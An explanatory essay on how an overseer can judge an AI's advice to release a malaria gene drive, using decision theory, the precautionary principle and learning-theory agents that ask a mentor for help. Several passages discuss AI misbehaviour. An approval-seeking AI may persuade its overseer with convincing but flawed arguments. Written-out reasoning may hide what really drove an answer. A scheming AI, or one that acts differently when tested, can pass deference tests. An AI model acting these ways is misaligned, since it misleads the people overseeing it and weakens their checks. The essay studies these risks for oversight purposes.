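Suppose the AI argues that releasing the gene drive has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing an ecological disaster. The overseer thinks the argument has a 10% chance of being flawed and that, if it is, the chance of disaster is 5%. The total chance of disaster is then 0.0001 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1, or about 0.5%, some fifty times the AI's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw. If the AI instead estimated the risk at one in a million, using a cleverer argument that was just as likely to be flawed, the total would barely change.

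To lower the total, she has to make a flaw less likely, which depends on where it might be. Ord and colleagues distinguish the background theory, the model that applies the theory to the case, and the calculation:

P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculation correct).

Lord Kelvin estimated the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years using a theory that left out the heat from radioactive decay, which nobody yet knew about. The Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 was far more powerful than predicted because the model wrongly treated lithium-7 as inert. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 through a calculation error, when one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

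For the drive, she might be 99% confident in the theory of how genes spread, 92% confident in the model of this mosquito and its surroundings, and 99% confident in the calculation. Multiplying these gives about 90%, which is one way to arrive at a 10% chance of a flaw. If another team redid the calculation perfectly, that chance would fall only to about 9%. Ecologists could lower it much more by improving the model.

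A second argument also helps if it has different weak points. In 2008, physicists used several arguments to assess whether the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, could create dangerous black holes. They expected any such black holes to evaporate at once. If that was wrong, they expected the black holes to keep their electric charge, in which case Earth would already have survived equally dangerous ones produced by cosmic rays. If that was wrong too, either the black holes would take longer than Earth's natural lifetime to consume it, or similar ones produced by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

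The overseer might find evidence that doesn't depend on the AI's ecological model if spraying had suppressed the same mosquito in some district for many years without visible harm to other species. If the argument from this evidence and the argument from the AI's model each had an independent 10% chance of being flawed, both would be flawed 1% of the time, and the risk would fall from 0.5% to about 0.06%. But if both relied on the same incomplete survey of local wildlife, they might both be flawed 5% of the time, and the risk would be about 0.26%.

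### When the AI argues better than she does

The physicists who checked each other's work on the atmosphere were roughly equals, but the overseer is reading an argument by an AI that may know far more than she does and be better at convincing people. The more often a bad argument would also convince her, the weaker her being convinced is as evidence that the AI is right.

Suppose she starts out 80% confident in the advice, the figure for w = 0.64, and the AI can convince her of 95% of its right recommendations and 80% of its wrong ones. If it convinces her, the odds that the advice is right rise from 4:1 to 4.75:1 (4 × 95/80), so her confidence rises only from 80% to about 83%. If the AI could convince her of only 20% of its wrong recommendations, her confidence would rise to 95%.

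The overseer may well be closer to the first case. Skill at persuasion can make a false conclusion convincing, and an approval-directed agent might use it that way without intending to deceive. Such an agent chooses whatever it expects its overseer to rate highly, and people tend to rate convincing arguments highly whether or not they are right.

She could try to check whether the stated argument is what produced the advice. Many AI systems write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this text for signs that a system is taking shortcuts or pursuing some other aim. But the text can leave out what drove the answer, so reading it is a weak check.

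An easy test is to ask the AI for its best case against releasing the drive. If that case convinces her just as thoroughly, her conviction is weak evidence that either case is right.

Spot checks are another option when an argument is too long to read in full. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and experts examine 50 at random. They will almost certainly find an error if 100 of the steps are faulty, but they have only a 5% chance of finding a single faulty step, even if the whole conclusion depends on it. Random checks are good at revealing general carelessness, but they can miss an omission like the one at Castle Bravo, because it would not be among the 1,000 steps.

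### Asking other judges

The overseer can be more confident in releasing the drive if other people and other AI systems also recommend it. Suppose she starts out thinking that releasing it and holding back are equally likely to be right, then consults three judges who are each right 80% of the time. If the judges err independently and all three favour release, the probability that release is right is 0.8³/(0.8³ + 0.2³), or about 98%.

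Now suppose the three judges have all read the same paper, and there is a 15% chance that it misleads them all. Otherwise they err independently, and each is still right 80% of the time overall. When all three agree, they are now right only about 83% of the time. Adding more judges of the same kind would not help much, because most of them would still be wrong whenever the paper misled them, even if there were a hundred.

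AI systems are likely to share errors in this way because their developers train them on much the same books, papers and websites, and often on similar kinds of human feedback. If the published research omits a bat that feeds mainly on this mosquito, every system trained on that research may miss it too. Running ten copies of one model adds even less evidence. The copies may make different random errors, but they have learned the same facts and the same ways of reasoning.

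Human experts are not necessarily independent either. Ord and colleagues mention that scientists counted 48 human chromosomes instead of 46 for more than 30 years. They also warn about expectation bias, the tendency to reach the answer you hoped for. Staff who have spent their careers fighting malaria may hope that the drive is safe, and campaigners against genetic engineering may hope that it is not.

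The overseer can make her judges more independent:

- She can ask for their opinions before they see the AI's advice or each other's.
- She can give them the raw data instead of the AI's summary.
- She can include people who know different things, such as field entomologists, farmers and health officials from neighbouring countries.
- She can ask one of them to build the best case against the release.

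A well-chosen panel could tell her about the overlooked bat. But none of its members has seen how a wild mosquito population responds to a drive, so even independent judges can only make educated guesses about the last claim in the table.

### Testing the AI on work that is hard to check

The remaining option returns to the AI's own performance, but on work chosen to resemble the new decision in the ways that matter. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, proposes tests of this sort in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*. He is concerned with handing AI systems nearly all the work of making later systems safe, much of which people could not check. His tests ask whether a system that does well where people can check its work also does well where they can't:

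- **Analogous fields.** The AI works in a field that people already understand, such as string theory, after its developers have kept the known results out of its training data. Experts then compare its progress with what physicists actually found.
- **Work tests.** The AI does smaller pieces of the real job, which people can still judge.
- **Unpublished research.** Some organisations have findings that they never published. If the AI reaches them independently, it can't have copied them.
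- **Varied oversight.** Developers train versions of the AI with weaker checking, or only on shorter tasks, and measure how much worse they do on harder and longer ones. Ideally this produces a trend that people can extend to work nobody can check.

The overseer could adapt the first of these. Suppose researchers trained an AI on records from before each of 40 past releases and invasions, such as the myxoma virus in Australia, and asked it to predict what followed. This would give it a record with organisms that spread by themselves, a category with no cases in the reference-class table. If 15 of the 40 ended in serious ecological damage, predicting all 15 would be impressive, but an AI with about an 18% chance of missing each one would still do so one time in twenty. The result would also be weak evidence about the overseer's own AI unless it reasons like the tested AI, which would have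 learned from older and scantier records.

Greenblatt's proposal mostly sets aside scheming, in which an AI pretends to share people's aims while pursuing its own, and AIs that behave differently because they can tell they are in a test. He assumes that developers have dealt with both problems separately. An AI with either problem could predict all 15 disasters correctly and still give bad advice about the drive. Even without these problems, Redwood Research does not expect the tests to "provide high levels of assurance". People may judge the answers badly, developers may tune the AI to the tests, and no test can include an action that is too dangerous to try.

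There is a lower standard, which compares the AI with the people it would replace. AI safety researchers face this choice in their own work, since AI agents may become able to take it over. Handing over would be safer than keeping people in charge if two conditions held:

- **Capability.** The agents are better than the researchers at everything that matters for the task. Evidence could come from months of working with them, and from removing recent research from their training data to see whether they rediscover it.
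- **Trust.** The agents are about as safe as they appear in tests, and stay safer than the researchers until the task is finished.

The trust condition is harder to establish. The main argument for it is that an AI which behaves well in tests will probably behave well in the task itself, provided the tests are similar enough to the task and the AI is not faking. When no test can be similar enough, the agents might move to harder work in small steps, testing themselves and correcting any drift before each new step. That may suit a research programme with thousands of tasks, but it doesn't suit the gene drive, because going from cages to a self-spreading release is a large step that the agents could not reverse.

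### Should the AI's verdict replace her reasons?

By this stage the overseer has reasons of her own, including cage results, an estimate of the chance of a flaw, and perhaps an ecologist's dissent. AI preemptionism would replace these reasons with the AI's verdict, while Lange's total evidence view would weigh the verdict alongside them. The choice between these views matters more now than it did when she had only the AI's record.

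Suppose she gives the AI's recommendation an 80% chance of being right, and then an ecologist who is right 70% of the time on such questions advises against the release. If their errors are independent, the odds in favour of the release fall from 4:1 to about 1.7:1 (4 × 3/7), and her confidence falls to 63%, whereas a preemptionist's would stay at 80%.

Preemptionists have a point if the AI has already considered the ecologist's objection, because counting it again would pull the overseer away from a better-informed verdict. She can partly test for this by putting the objection to the AI and asking for a new assessment, as Lange suggests, though the AI might also talk her out of a good objection. Lange points out that AI systems lack the hesitation and self-doubt that often help people notice when an expert is beyond her competence. And if an AI gives a verdict without reasons, a user who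 has dropped her own reasons no longer has any.

For the gene drive, it is better to weigh the AI's advice than to let it replace the user's own judgment. Preemptionism supports replacement only when the source has proved more reliable than the user in the domain concerned. The AI has proved more reliable on nets and insecticides but not on self-spreading organisms. Lange thinks few current systems would easily qualify as authorities, though some narrow medical imaging systems come close after rigorous clinical validation.

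How much difference it makes to weigh the AI's opinion against other evidence depends on the claim. The overseer can weigh the AI's claims about inheritance against her own cage results. She has almost nothing except the ecologist's opinion to weigh against the AI's opinion on whether a worse insect would move in.

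## When is it better to wait than to act on the AI's advice?

Besides accepting or rejecting the AI's advice, the overseer can put off the release, run a trial, and decide when she has the results. The trial may reveal in time that the drive is harmful, but if the drive is safe, the delay means more deaths from malaria. The case for waiting depends on how likely the advice is to be wrong, how much harm a bad release would do, and how much she could learn from a trial.

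### Option value

Economists worked out the general argument for waiting in the 1970s. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) are both about decisions in which only one of the choices is irreversible. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. If the government kept the forests, it could still build the road later, but once it built the road, it could not get the forests back. If it expects to learn more about what the forests are worth, keeping them has an extra benefit called option value, which is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known.

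Suppose a valley will be worth 6 in the future if a planner develops it, and either 0 or 10, with equal probability, if she preserves it. If she has to decide today, she compares 6 with an average of 5 and develops. But if she can preserve the valley for now and learn its value before she decides, she will keep it if it is worth 10 and develop it for 6 if it is worth 0, which gives her 8 on average. The option value is 8 − 6 = 2, so she should develop today only if doing so brings an immediate gain of more than 2.

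Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general formula. If P is the future value of the land when preserved, D its future value when developed, and E stands for the expected value, then

option value = E[max(P, D)] − max(E[P], E[D]).

The first term is what the planner expects if she chooses after learning the facts, and the second is what she expects if she chooses before. The first can't be smaller than the second, because she could always ignore what she learned and make the choice she would have made without it. This holds even if she is indifferent to risk, and Henry proved that such a planner will make irreversible decisions too often if she replaces uncertain values with their averages.

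Option value can be large even when the safe choice has a lower expected benefit. Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, analyzed a partly hypothetical case in Jalisco, Mexico, where researchers had found a perennial wild relative of maize. Breeders might use the plant to produce cheaper maize, but only if the land stayed wild. They gave preservation a 25% chance of bringing any future benefit. The expected future benefit of preservation was $0.763 billion, against $3.111 billion for development. Preserving the land still had an option value of $0.328 billion, so developing it at once made sense only if the immediate benefits exceeded those of preservation by more than that amount.

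The argument has limits that matter for the gene drive. Fisher points out that postponing a decision gains nothing if the decider learns nothing in the meantime. The OECD likewise treats the opportunity to learn as a necessary element, alongside uncertainty and irreversibility. Fisher and Hanemann also assume that the planner learns equally well whether or not she develops the land. Their earlier note, *Quasi-Option Value* (1985), calls this independent learning. The assumption suits the wild maize, since researchers can study the plant without the development that would destroy it. It suits the drive less well, because the overseer might learn some of the most important facts only by releasing the drive.

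Fisher and Hanemann proved their result only for all-or-nothing choices. Many decisions can be carried out in part, as when a government builds half of a road. But releasing a self-spreading gene drive is close to all-or-nothing, because even a small release can grow into a large one.

Fisher and Hanemann's planner maximises expected value, and she arrives at the option value by including later learning in her calculation. Li (2026), in *Metis AI*, applies Arrow and Fisher's work to AI and argues that systems which maximise expected value lean towards irreversible action because they treat an evolving commitment as a one-shot calculation. A system that did this would commit too early, but as the planner shows, a system can maximise expected value without making this mistake.

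The overseer can check for the mistake by asking whether the AI compared releasing the drive now with releasing it after a trial, or only with never releasing it. She can't settle this from the AI's record, because in most of the 1,000 earlier decisions she could easily reverse a bad choice, so there was little to gain from waiting.

### A two-period model of the gene drive

A simple model shows when waiting is best. Suppose there are two periods of equal length, and the overseer can release the drive at the start of either one. The model needs four quantities:

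- B is the benefit of a good release in each period, mainly the lives it saves.
- L is the total loss from a bad release, which is permanent and equally large whenever she releases the drive.
- p is the probability that the AI's advice is right, so that the release would be good.
- q is the probability that a trial in the first period catches a bad release. The trial itself does no harm and never raises a false alarm about a good release.

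If she releases the drive now, she gets 2B if the advice is right and loses L if it is wrong, so the expected value is 2pB − (1 − p)L.

If she waits, she gives up the first period's benefit. She then releases the drive unless the trial raises an alarm, so she suffers the loss only if the drive is bad and the trial misses it. The expected value of waiting is pB − (1 − p)(1 − q)L. The value of never releasing the drive is zero.

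Waiting beats releasing now when the loss it is expected to prevent, (1 − p)qL, is larger than the benefit it gives up, pB. Waiting beats never releasing when its own expected value is above zero. Putting the two conditions together, waiting is best when

p/((1 − p)q) < L/B < p/((1 − p)(1 − q)).

Below this range she should release the drive now, and above it she should never release it.

Suppose the trial is fairly good, with q = 0.8. If the AI's record carries over fully, p is 0.97 and waiting is best when L/B is between about 40 and 162. If the transfer probability is only 0.64, p falls to about 0.80 and the range becomes 5 to 20. For example, suppose a good release would save 10,000 lives per period. At p = 0.80, she should wait if a bad release would do as much harm as 50,000 to 200,000 deaths.

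A fall in p does not always make waiting more attractive. Suppose L/B is 30. Waiting is then best only when p is between about 0.86 and 0.96, which corresponds to a transfer probability between 0.76 and 0.98. At a higher p, such as 0.97, she should release the drive at once, and at a lower p, such as 0.80, she should never release it. So two people who agree about the harm and the benefits could disagree about whether to release the drive, with neither wanting a trial, because they disagree about how likely the AI's skill is to carry over.

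The trial can also justify a release that she would otherwise have to reject. At p = 0.80 and L/B = 10, releasing now has an expected value of 1.6B − 2B = −0.4B, so she would refuse if she had to choose today. But if the drive passes the trial, the odds that it is good rise from 4:1 to 20:1, or from 80% to about 95%, and she can reasonably go ahead. Waiting has an expected value of 0.4B. Supporters of the drive therefore also have a reason to want a trial.

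### How much does the trial have to teach?

The range shrinks to a single point at q = 0.5 and disappears below that, so in this model a trial that catches half or fewer of the bad releases is never worth waiting for. She does at least as well by releasing now or refusing for good, depending on L/B.

That threshold is as high as one half because waiting gives up half the benefits. If a good release brought benefits for ten periods and the trial took only one, waiting would give up a tenth of them. The lower end of the range would stay the same, but the upper end would be nine times as high. With p = 0.80 and q = 0.8, waiting would be best for any L/B between 5 and 180, and even a trial that caught only 15% of bad releases could be worth running. When more years of benefit lie ahead, a less informative trial is enough for her to justify a short delay.

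False alarms, by contrast, narrow the range in which waiting is better. If the trial in the two-period model also raised an alarm about one safe drive in five, the range at p = 0.80 would shrink from 5–20 to 6–16, because waiting would sometimes lead to the rejection of a safe drive.

The value of q depends on how well the trial detects the most likely problems. Suppose ecological effects account for 80% of the chance that the release is bad, and genetics and mosquito behaviour account for the other 20%. A cage trial might detect 95% of the genetic and behavioural problems but only 5% of the ecological ones, so q = 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.23. A trial on a remote island, using a drive designed to stop after a number of generations, might detect 90% of the genetic and behavioural problems and 75% of the ecological ones, for a q of 0.78, but it could take several years.

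Suppose the benefits of a good release last 20 years, the cage trial takes one year, the island trial takes five, and p is 0.80. The table gives the expected value of each option, measured in years of benefit from a good release.

| Harm from a bad release | Release now | Cage trial first | Island trial first |
|---|---|---|---|
| As bad as losing 10 years of benefit | 14.0 | 13.7 | 11.6 |
| As bad as losing 60 years of benefit | 4.0 | 6.0 | 9.4 |

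If the harm is moderate, she should not wait even a year. If it is severe, the long trial on the island is worth running. The cage trial is a poor substitute, although it is quicker and probably easier to get approved.

These figures make the island trial look slightly better than it is. Mosquitoes might leave the island on a boat, so the trial carries some risk. The trial would also use a different drive from the one the AI recommends, which has no built-in limit, so good results would only partly apply.

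The overseer should also be careful about letting the AI design the trial. If the AI has overlooked a bat that feeds on these mosquitoes, it may well design a trial in which nobody counts bats. The trial would then miss the kind of mistake that makes the advice wrong, and its true q would be much lower than it appears. She could ask ecologists who have not seen the AI's analysis to decide what to measure.

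### The precautionary principle

To use the model, the overseer needs values of p and L that she may be unable to estimate. Many people would say that she should then avoid the worst possible outcome. This idea underlies the precautionary principle, a family of rules that favour avoiding a grave possible harm before anyone has established its probability.

Sunstein's *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) traces the rules through several international documents, and they differ a good deal in strength. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage, which is compatible with releasing the drive. The United Nations World Charter for Nature of 1982 is much stricter. It would rule out the drive, because it holds that "the activities should not proceed" where people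 do not fully understand their potential adverse effects. The Wingspread Declaration, which a group of scientists, officials, lawyers and activists issued in 1998, places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. Here that would be the overseer, or perhaps the AI.

In 1979, the philosopher Hans Jonas made a moral argument for precaution, proposing what Li and others translate as a "heuristics of fear". When the stakes are high enough, he argued, people should give the bad prognosis priority over the good one, even if they can't say which is more likely. He reasoned that evolution can withstand many failures because it proceeds by small steps, whereas modern technology takes large steps and cannot. Technologies also gain momentum, he argued, so people have more freedom at the beginning than later. And he held that although a person may risk her own interests, she has no right to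 risk everything that other people depend on.

All of this applies closely to a gene drive, especially the point about momentum. But Jonas was mainly concerned with threats to humanity's existence or its essential character, and a severe ecological loss in one region would probably fall short of that. He also thought that people could take greater risks to escape a terrible evil than to improve a tolerable situation, and malaria is a terrible evil for the families who live with it. His argument would count much more heavily against a gene drive that removed a mosquito whose bites only itch than against one that removed a mosquito that spreads malaria.

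Stephen Gardiner, another philosopher, tried in 2006 to say exactly when precaution is reasonable. His version uses the maximin rule, which tells a person to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Applied everywhere, the rule would be absurd, since nobody could cross a road to buy food. Gardiner, drawing on John Rawls, limited it to cases that meet these conditions:

- The decider has no reliable information about the probabilities.
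- She cares relatively little about what she could gain beyond the outcome that maximin guarantees her.
- The other options have outcomes that she could not accept.
- The threats she considers are realistic and not merely imaginable.

The overseer could argue that the drive meets the first condition, given how much of w is guesswork. It plausibly meets the third and fourth too, if ecologists can describe how it might cause serious harm. It clearly fails the second, because if she refuses, she guarantees only that malaria continues, and the gain she gives up is the survival of many children. Gardiner's conditions would fit better in a country with very little malaria.

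She has options other than maximin even when she distrusts her probabilities. The next table shows the expected value of each choice for three values of p she might find credible, using the two-period model with B = 1, L = 10 and q = 0.8.

| Probability that the advice is right | Release now | Wait for the trial | Never release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 1.64 | 0.91 | 0 |
| 0.80 | −0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
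| 0.60 | −2.80 | −0.20 | 0 |

If she chose by the worst figure in each column, a rule called maximin, she would never release the drive. But she could also compare how far each choice might fall short of the best one. Releasing now could fall short by up to 2.80 (if p is 0.60), never releasing by up to 1.64 (if p is 0.97), and waiting by up to 0.73. In this example she can see that waiting is a reasonable choice without knowing p, whereas maximin gives no weight to the lives she might save. The same question arises for designers who want to build pessimism into the AI.

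### Does precaution forbid everything?

Sunstein's main objection is that the strong forms of the principle give no guidance. He calls them "literally paralyzing" because every option carries risks. They would forbid the overseer to release the drive, because she can't rule out that it will damage an ecosystem. They would also forbid her to refuse, because that would leave people exposed to malaria, or to wait for a trial, because people would remain exposed until it ended.

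Sunstein argues that many people think the principle tells them what to do because they notice only some of the risks. People dislike losses more than they like gains of the same size, so they give more weight to a bat that disappears than to a child who would have lived. They tend to believe that nature is benign, and they worry more about unfamiliar risks than familiar ones, even when the familiar ones are larger. An overseer who has read malaria reports for twenty years might be especially prone to this because she has got used to the deaths.

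Sandin offers a partial reply in an analysis of what precaution means, arguing that a precaution is always against something in particular, which people should name. Refusing to release the gene drive is a precaution against ecological harm, while releasing it is a precaution against malaria. This removes the apparent contradiction, but the overseer must still decide which harm to guard against.

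The philosopher Daniel Steel argues that a version of the precautionary principle must specify how serious a harm has to be, and how much evidence there has to be for it, before a precaution is called for. He adds that nobody may use a version to justify a precaution that the same version would also count against. If several precautions pass this test, people should prefer the least costly one.

Suppose malaria kills 20,000 people a year in the overseer's country, and a good drive would save nearly all of them. A version of the principle that applied to any plausible threat to human life would fail Steel's test, since it would count against the release and every alternative. But suppose she applies the principle only to plausible harms at least as bad as 100,000 deaths, and ecologists think a bad release could be that harmful. The principle then rules out releasing the drive at once. It allows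 a two-year trial, because the delay would lead to at most about 40,000 deaths, but not a permanent refusal, because the deaths would pass 100,000 after five years.

So precaution can give definite advice, and here it favours waiting, with a time limit. But that advice depends on a threshold she chose herself. A threshold of 30,000 deaths would rule out even the two-year trial, and she would face Sunstein's problem again.

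Martin Peterson made a more formal objection in 2006. He argued that the precautionary principle conflicts with other requirements of rational choice, and so cannot serve as a rule for making decisions (Boyer-Kassem 2017, *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*). The conflict is clearest between two of his conditions. The first, his version of the principle, is roughly that people should prefer the act less likely to end in catastrophe when the possible catastrophes are equally bad. The second is that a small enough change in the risk of catastrophe can be balanced by a change in ordinary benefits.

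For example, one drive might have a 0.500% chance of causing an ecological disaster, while another has a 0.499% chance but would save only a tenth as many people. Peterson's version of the principle favours the second drive, however many fewer lives it saves. The balancing requirement implies that enough extra lives must outweigh such a tiny difference in risk.

A defender of the precautionary principle could deny that catastrophes can always be weighed against ordinary benefits. That is easier to maintain about the end of humanity than about a 0.001% chance of an ecological disaster. It seems better to give up the absolute priority of avoiding catastrophe, and either give the risk of catastrophe extra weight or apply precaution only above some level of risk. A weaker rule of this kind avoids the counterexample, but it requires the overseer to compare risks and benefits, which the principle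 was supposed to spare her.

People also disagree about whether the principle should be a rule for choosing between actions at all. Carter and Peterson note that it has no standard interpretation as such a rule. Others treat it as a rule about evidence, under which people should demand unusually strong evidence before they accept that a new technology is safe. That reading suits the overseer's problem, because it implies that 970 successes with nets and insecticides shouldn't count as proof that the drive is safe. However, it doesn't settle what she should do while she lacks proof.

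*There is no core to precaution* (2009) rejects the search for a single principle and argues that a handful of precautionary practices from navigation match people's intuitions better than Gardiner's rule does. A malaria programme could adopt its own practices, such as trying a self-limiting drive before a self-spreading one, keeping a breeding stock of wild mosquitoes, and having a second drive ready that might overwrite the first. These measures reduce L or raise q, so they would help her whichever theory of precaution she accepted.

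### When waiting cannot be undone

Waiting can also cause irreversible losses. The overseer may be able to release the drive later, but the people who die during the trial are lost for good. The forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* points out that delay often reduces the benefits gradually and sometimes means missing a key window of opportunity.

This happened to the Christmas Island pipistrelle, a tiny bat that lived only on an Australian island in the Indian Ocean. Early in 2009, biologists warned that very few were left and urged the government to capture some for breeding. The government sought more expert advice and approved a rescue in the middle of the year. When a team reached the island in August, it found only one bat and failed to catch it. Nobody has detected the species since, and the International Union for Conservation of Nature declared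 it extinct in 2017.

Capturing the last bats would also have been a drastic step, and the breeding programme might have failed. But waiting could be irreversible too, because the government could act only while there were still bats to catch.

Let d be the probability that the chance to release the drive disappears during the trial, perhaps because a neighbouring country withdraws its consent or the laboratory loses its funding. The value of waiting is multiplied by 1 − d. Suppose p = 0.80, q = 0.8 and L/B = 6. If d is 0, releasing now is worth 0.4B and waiting is worth 0.56B, so she should wait. If d is above about 0.29, she should release the drive now.

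Delay can also become permanent if somebody proposes another modest-sounding trial after each success. At p = 0.80 and L/B = 10, the first trial is worth the wait. Once the drive has passed, the odds that it is good are 20:1, and a second trial that was just as good at catching the remaining problems would be worth waiting for only if L/B were above 25. Since L/B is only 10, she should release the drive. It would help her to write down, before the first trial, which results would stop the release and the date on which she will decide.

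## Can an AI be built to hand unfamiliar decisions to people?

So far, the overseer has had to notice for herself that the gene drive is unlike the AI's earlier work. It would be safer if the AI also noticed this and left the decision to her. Learning theorists have designed agents that ask a person for help instead of experimenting, and proved that they can avoid irreversible mistakes under certain assumptions. AI companies pursue a similar aim through written principles and training, but without proofs.

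### A pessimistic agent

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that uses a version of maximin. The agent is a reinforcement learner, so it learns to choose actions that earn a high reward, here a number from 0 to 1 at each step. It can also ask a mentor to choose an action in its place. The mentor can be a person or an existing policy that the designers know to be safe.

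The agent starts with a large collection of world-models. Each is a hypothesis about what the agent would observe, and what reward it would get, after any sequence of actions. The agent assigns each world-model a probability and updates it as observations come in. At every step it does the following:

1. It ranks the world-models by probability and keeps the most probable ones until together they make up more than a fixed share β of its belief.
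2. For each policy it could follow, it finds the kept world-model in which that policy would do worst.
3. It selects the policy with the best worst case. The value of that worst case is the agent's pessimistic value.
4. It picks one world-model and one hypothesis about the mentor's behaviour at random, according to their probabilities, and calculates how well the mentor would do in that world.
5. If the mentor would beat the pessimistic value by more than a random positive margin, the agent lets the mentor choose the action. It also does this whenever the pessimistic value is zero. Otherwise it follows its own policy.

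In symbols, the agent's own policy is the π that maximises

min V(π, ν),

where V(π, ν) is the expected value of following π if world-model ν is true, and the minimum runs over the kept world-models. Increasing β makes the agent more pessimistic, because it has to keep less probable world-models as well.

Suppose an agent like this ran the malaria programme itself and had four world-models, with these invented figures:

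| World-model | Probability | Value of releasing the drive | Value of continuing with bed nets |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drive works and does little harm | 60% | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Mosquitoes soon become resistant | 25% | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| A worse insect moves in | 12% | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Many other species die out | 3% | 0 | 0.5 |

On average, releasing the drive is worth about 0.70, so an agent that maximised expected value would release it. A pessimistic agent with β = 0.8 would also release it, because it would keep only the top two world-models, and the release is worth 0.6 in the worse of them. With β = 0.95 it would also keep the third, where the release is worth only 0.1, so it would continue with bed nets.

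Whether the agent asks the overseer depends on what it thinks she would do. Suppose β is 0.95 and the random margin is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, as in Cohen and Hutter's example. If the agent were sure she would release the drive, it would ask her at about 13% of steps, mostly when it happened to pick the optimistic first world-model. If it were sure she would continue with bed nets, it would never ask, because she could not beat its pessimistic value.

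The agent asks the mentor when the mentor might do better than the agent's own cautious plan, not simply because a decision is serious or unfamiliar. Otherwise, it avoids the untested action without consulting anyone. An overseer who wanted to hear about every promising but risky option would have to arrange that separately.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability of the agent asking its mentor falls towards zero over time, while the agent's policy comes to do at least as well as the mentor's. In one example, the agent does better. The mentor flips a fair coin to choose heads or tails, though heads earns a reward of 1 and tails only 1/2. However high β is, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time. They expect the agent to outperform human mentors on many real tasks, since people often miss patterns that are 99% likely to be real, but their argument for this is informal.

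### Events that have never happened

The main safety result concerns any kind of event that has not yet happened, such as the release of a self-spreading gene drive. If β is close enough to 1, then with high probability the agent never causes that event for the first time, so it happens only if the mentor takes the action that first causes it.

The proof uses an imaginary world-model, here called the doom model, that matches the true world exactly until the event happens and then gives zero reward forever. No observation before the event can therefore favour the true model over the doom model, so if β is high enough, the agent keeps the doom model among those it considers. The worst case for causing the event is then zero reward, and the agent chooses something else. If every action has a worst case of zero, it asks the mentor.

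The probability that the agent respects the precedent is at least

1 − (1 − β)/b,

where b is the probability that the agent gives the doom model at the start. If b is one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires 1 − β to be at most one in 100 million. At β = 0.95 the formula gives a large negative number, so it guarantees nothing. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor choose all the actions for a while first, so that the agent already has a good idea of the true world when it starts to act. If that raised b to one in 2,000, 1 − β could be as large as one in 200,000.

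The designers don't have to describe the event, or even think of it. This helps with the gene drive, where the overseer worries about claims missing from her list. But the theorem requires that the agent's world-models be able to represent the event, meaning that they can work out whether it has happened within the computing time and memory the designers allow them.

But the doom model can be built around a beneficial event as easily as a harmful one. An agent pessimistic enough to avoid the first ecological disaster would probably also avoid the first successful use of a new vaccine, unless its mentor chose it. Cohen and Hutter mention earlier experiments in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good. Designers can make the agent less pessimistic by lowering β, but as they do, they lose the guarantee for the events the agent considers least probable.

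### Asking about unfamiliar cases

An agent could also ask for help whenever its situation differs too much from those it knows. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies this approach. In each round, the agent sees a situation and either chooses an action or asks a mentor, who shows it what she would do. An action's payoff is the probability that it avoids a catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened before.

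Plaut and colleagues multiply the payoffs over all the rounds because the product is the probability of never having a catastrophe. As with repeated deference, small risks add up over many rounds, even if average performance, which the low-stakes bound measures, still looks excellent. As the number of rounds grows, they want the total difference between the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe and the agent's to approach zero, and they want the agent to ask the mentor in a shrinking share of rounds.

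The agent never sees the payoffs, since in real life people see only whether a disaster happened and not how probable it was. It therefore has to learn from what the mentor does, and it can do this only if her actions in one situation are informative about similar ones. Plaut and colleagues call this assumption local generalization:

|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ K‖x − x′‖.

- x is the present situation and x′ is another one.
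- π(x) is what the mentor would do in x, and π(x′) is what she would do in x′.
- μ(x, a) is the probability of avoiding catastrophe by taking action a in situation x.
- ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the two situations, and K is a fixed number.

If the agent copies what the mentor would do in a similar situation, the extra risk of catastrophe is at most K times the distance between the two situations. Suppose K is 0.1. If two districts are 0.2 apart, using the mentor's choice of insecticide from one in the other adds at most 0.02 to the probability of a catastrophe. If the gene drive is 12 units from everything the agent has asked about, the limit is 1.2. Since no probability can exceed 1, the mentor's earlier answers put no useful limit on the risk from the drive.

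Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory also relies on similarity but treats it as subjective. Here, the guarantee holds only if the distance matches the actual risk.

### Ask constantly or risk disaster

Local generalization alone is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, an agent that asks its mentor for help in a shrinking share of rounds becomes almost certain to cause a catastrophe as the number of rounds grows. This is true even if the mentor would certainly have avoided one.

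Their proof divides the possible situations into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions carries no risk and the other carries a small risk, and learning which is safe in one section doesn't help the agent identify the safe action in the others. There are too many sections for the agent to ask about most of them, so it has to guess. Each wrong guess carries only a small risk, but the agent makes so many that disaster becomes nearly inevitable.

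Suppose K is 1, there are 10,000 sections and a million rounds, and the agent asks 1,000 times. It has no information about at least 9,000 of the sections, so it guesses wrong in about 450,000 rounds. Each wrong guess has an average catastrophe risk of only one in 40,000, but the agent has less than a one-in-50,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe in every round.

The result is better if the mentor follows a rule that is simple enough to learn. The agent must know a class of rules that includes the mentor's, and the class must have a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of situations that its rules can sort into two groups in every possible way. Rules such as "spray if cases exceed some number" have a VC dimension of 1, because a single number separates the two groups. The situations must also be spread out to some degree, so that no adversary can choose them exactly. If an adversary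 can, the class must meet a stricter condition, finite Littlestone dimension.

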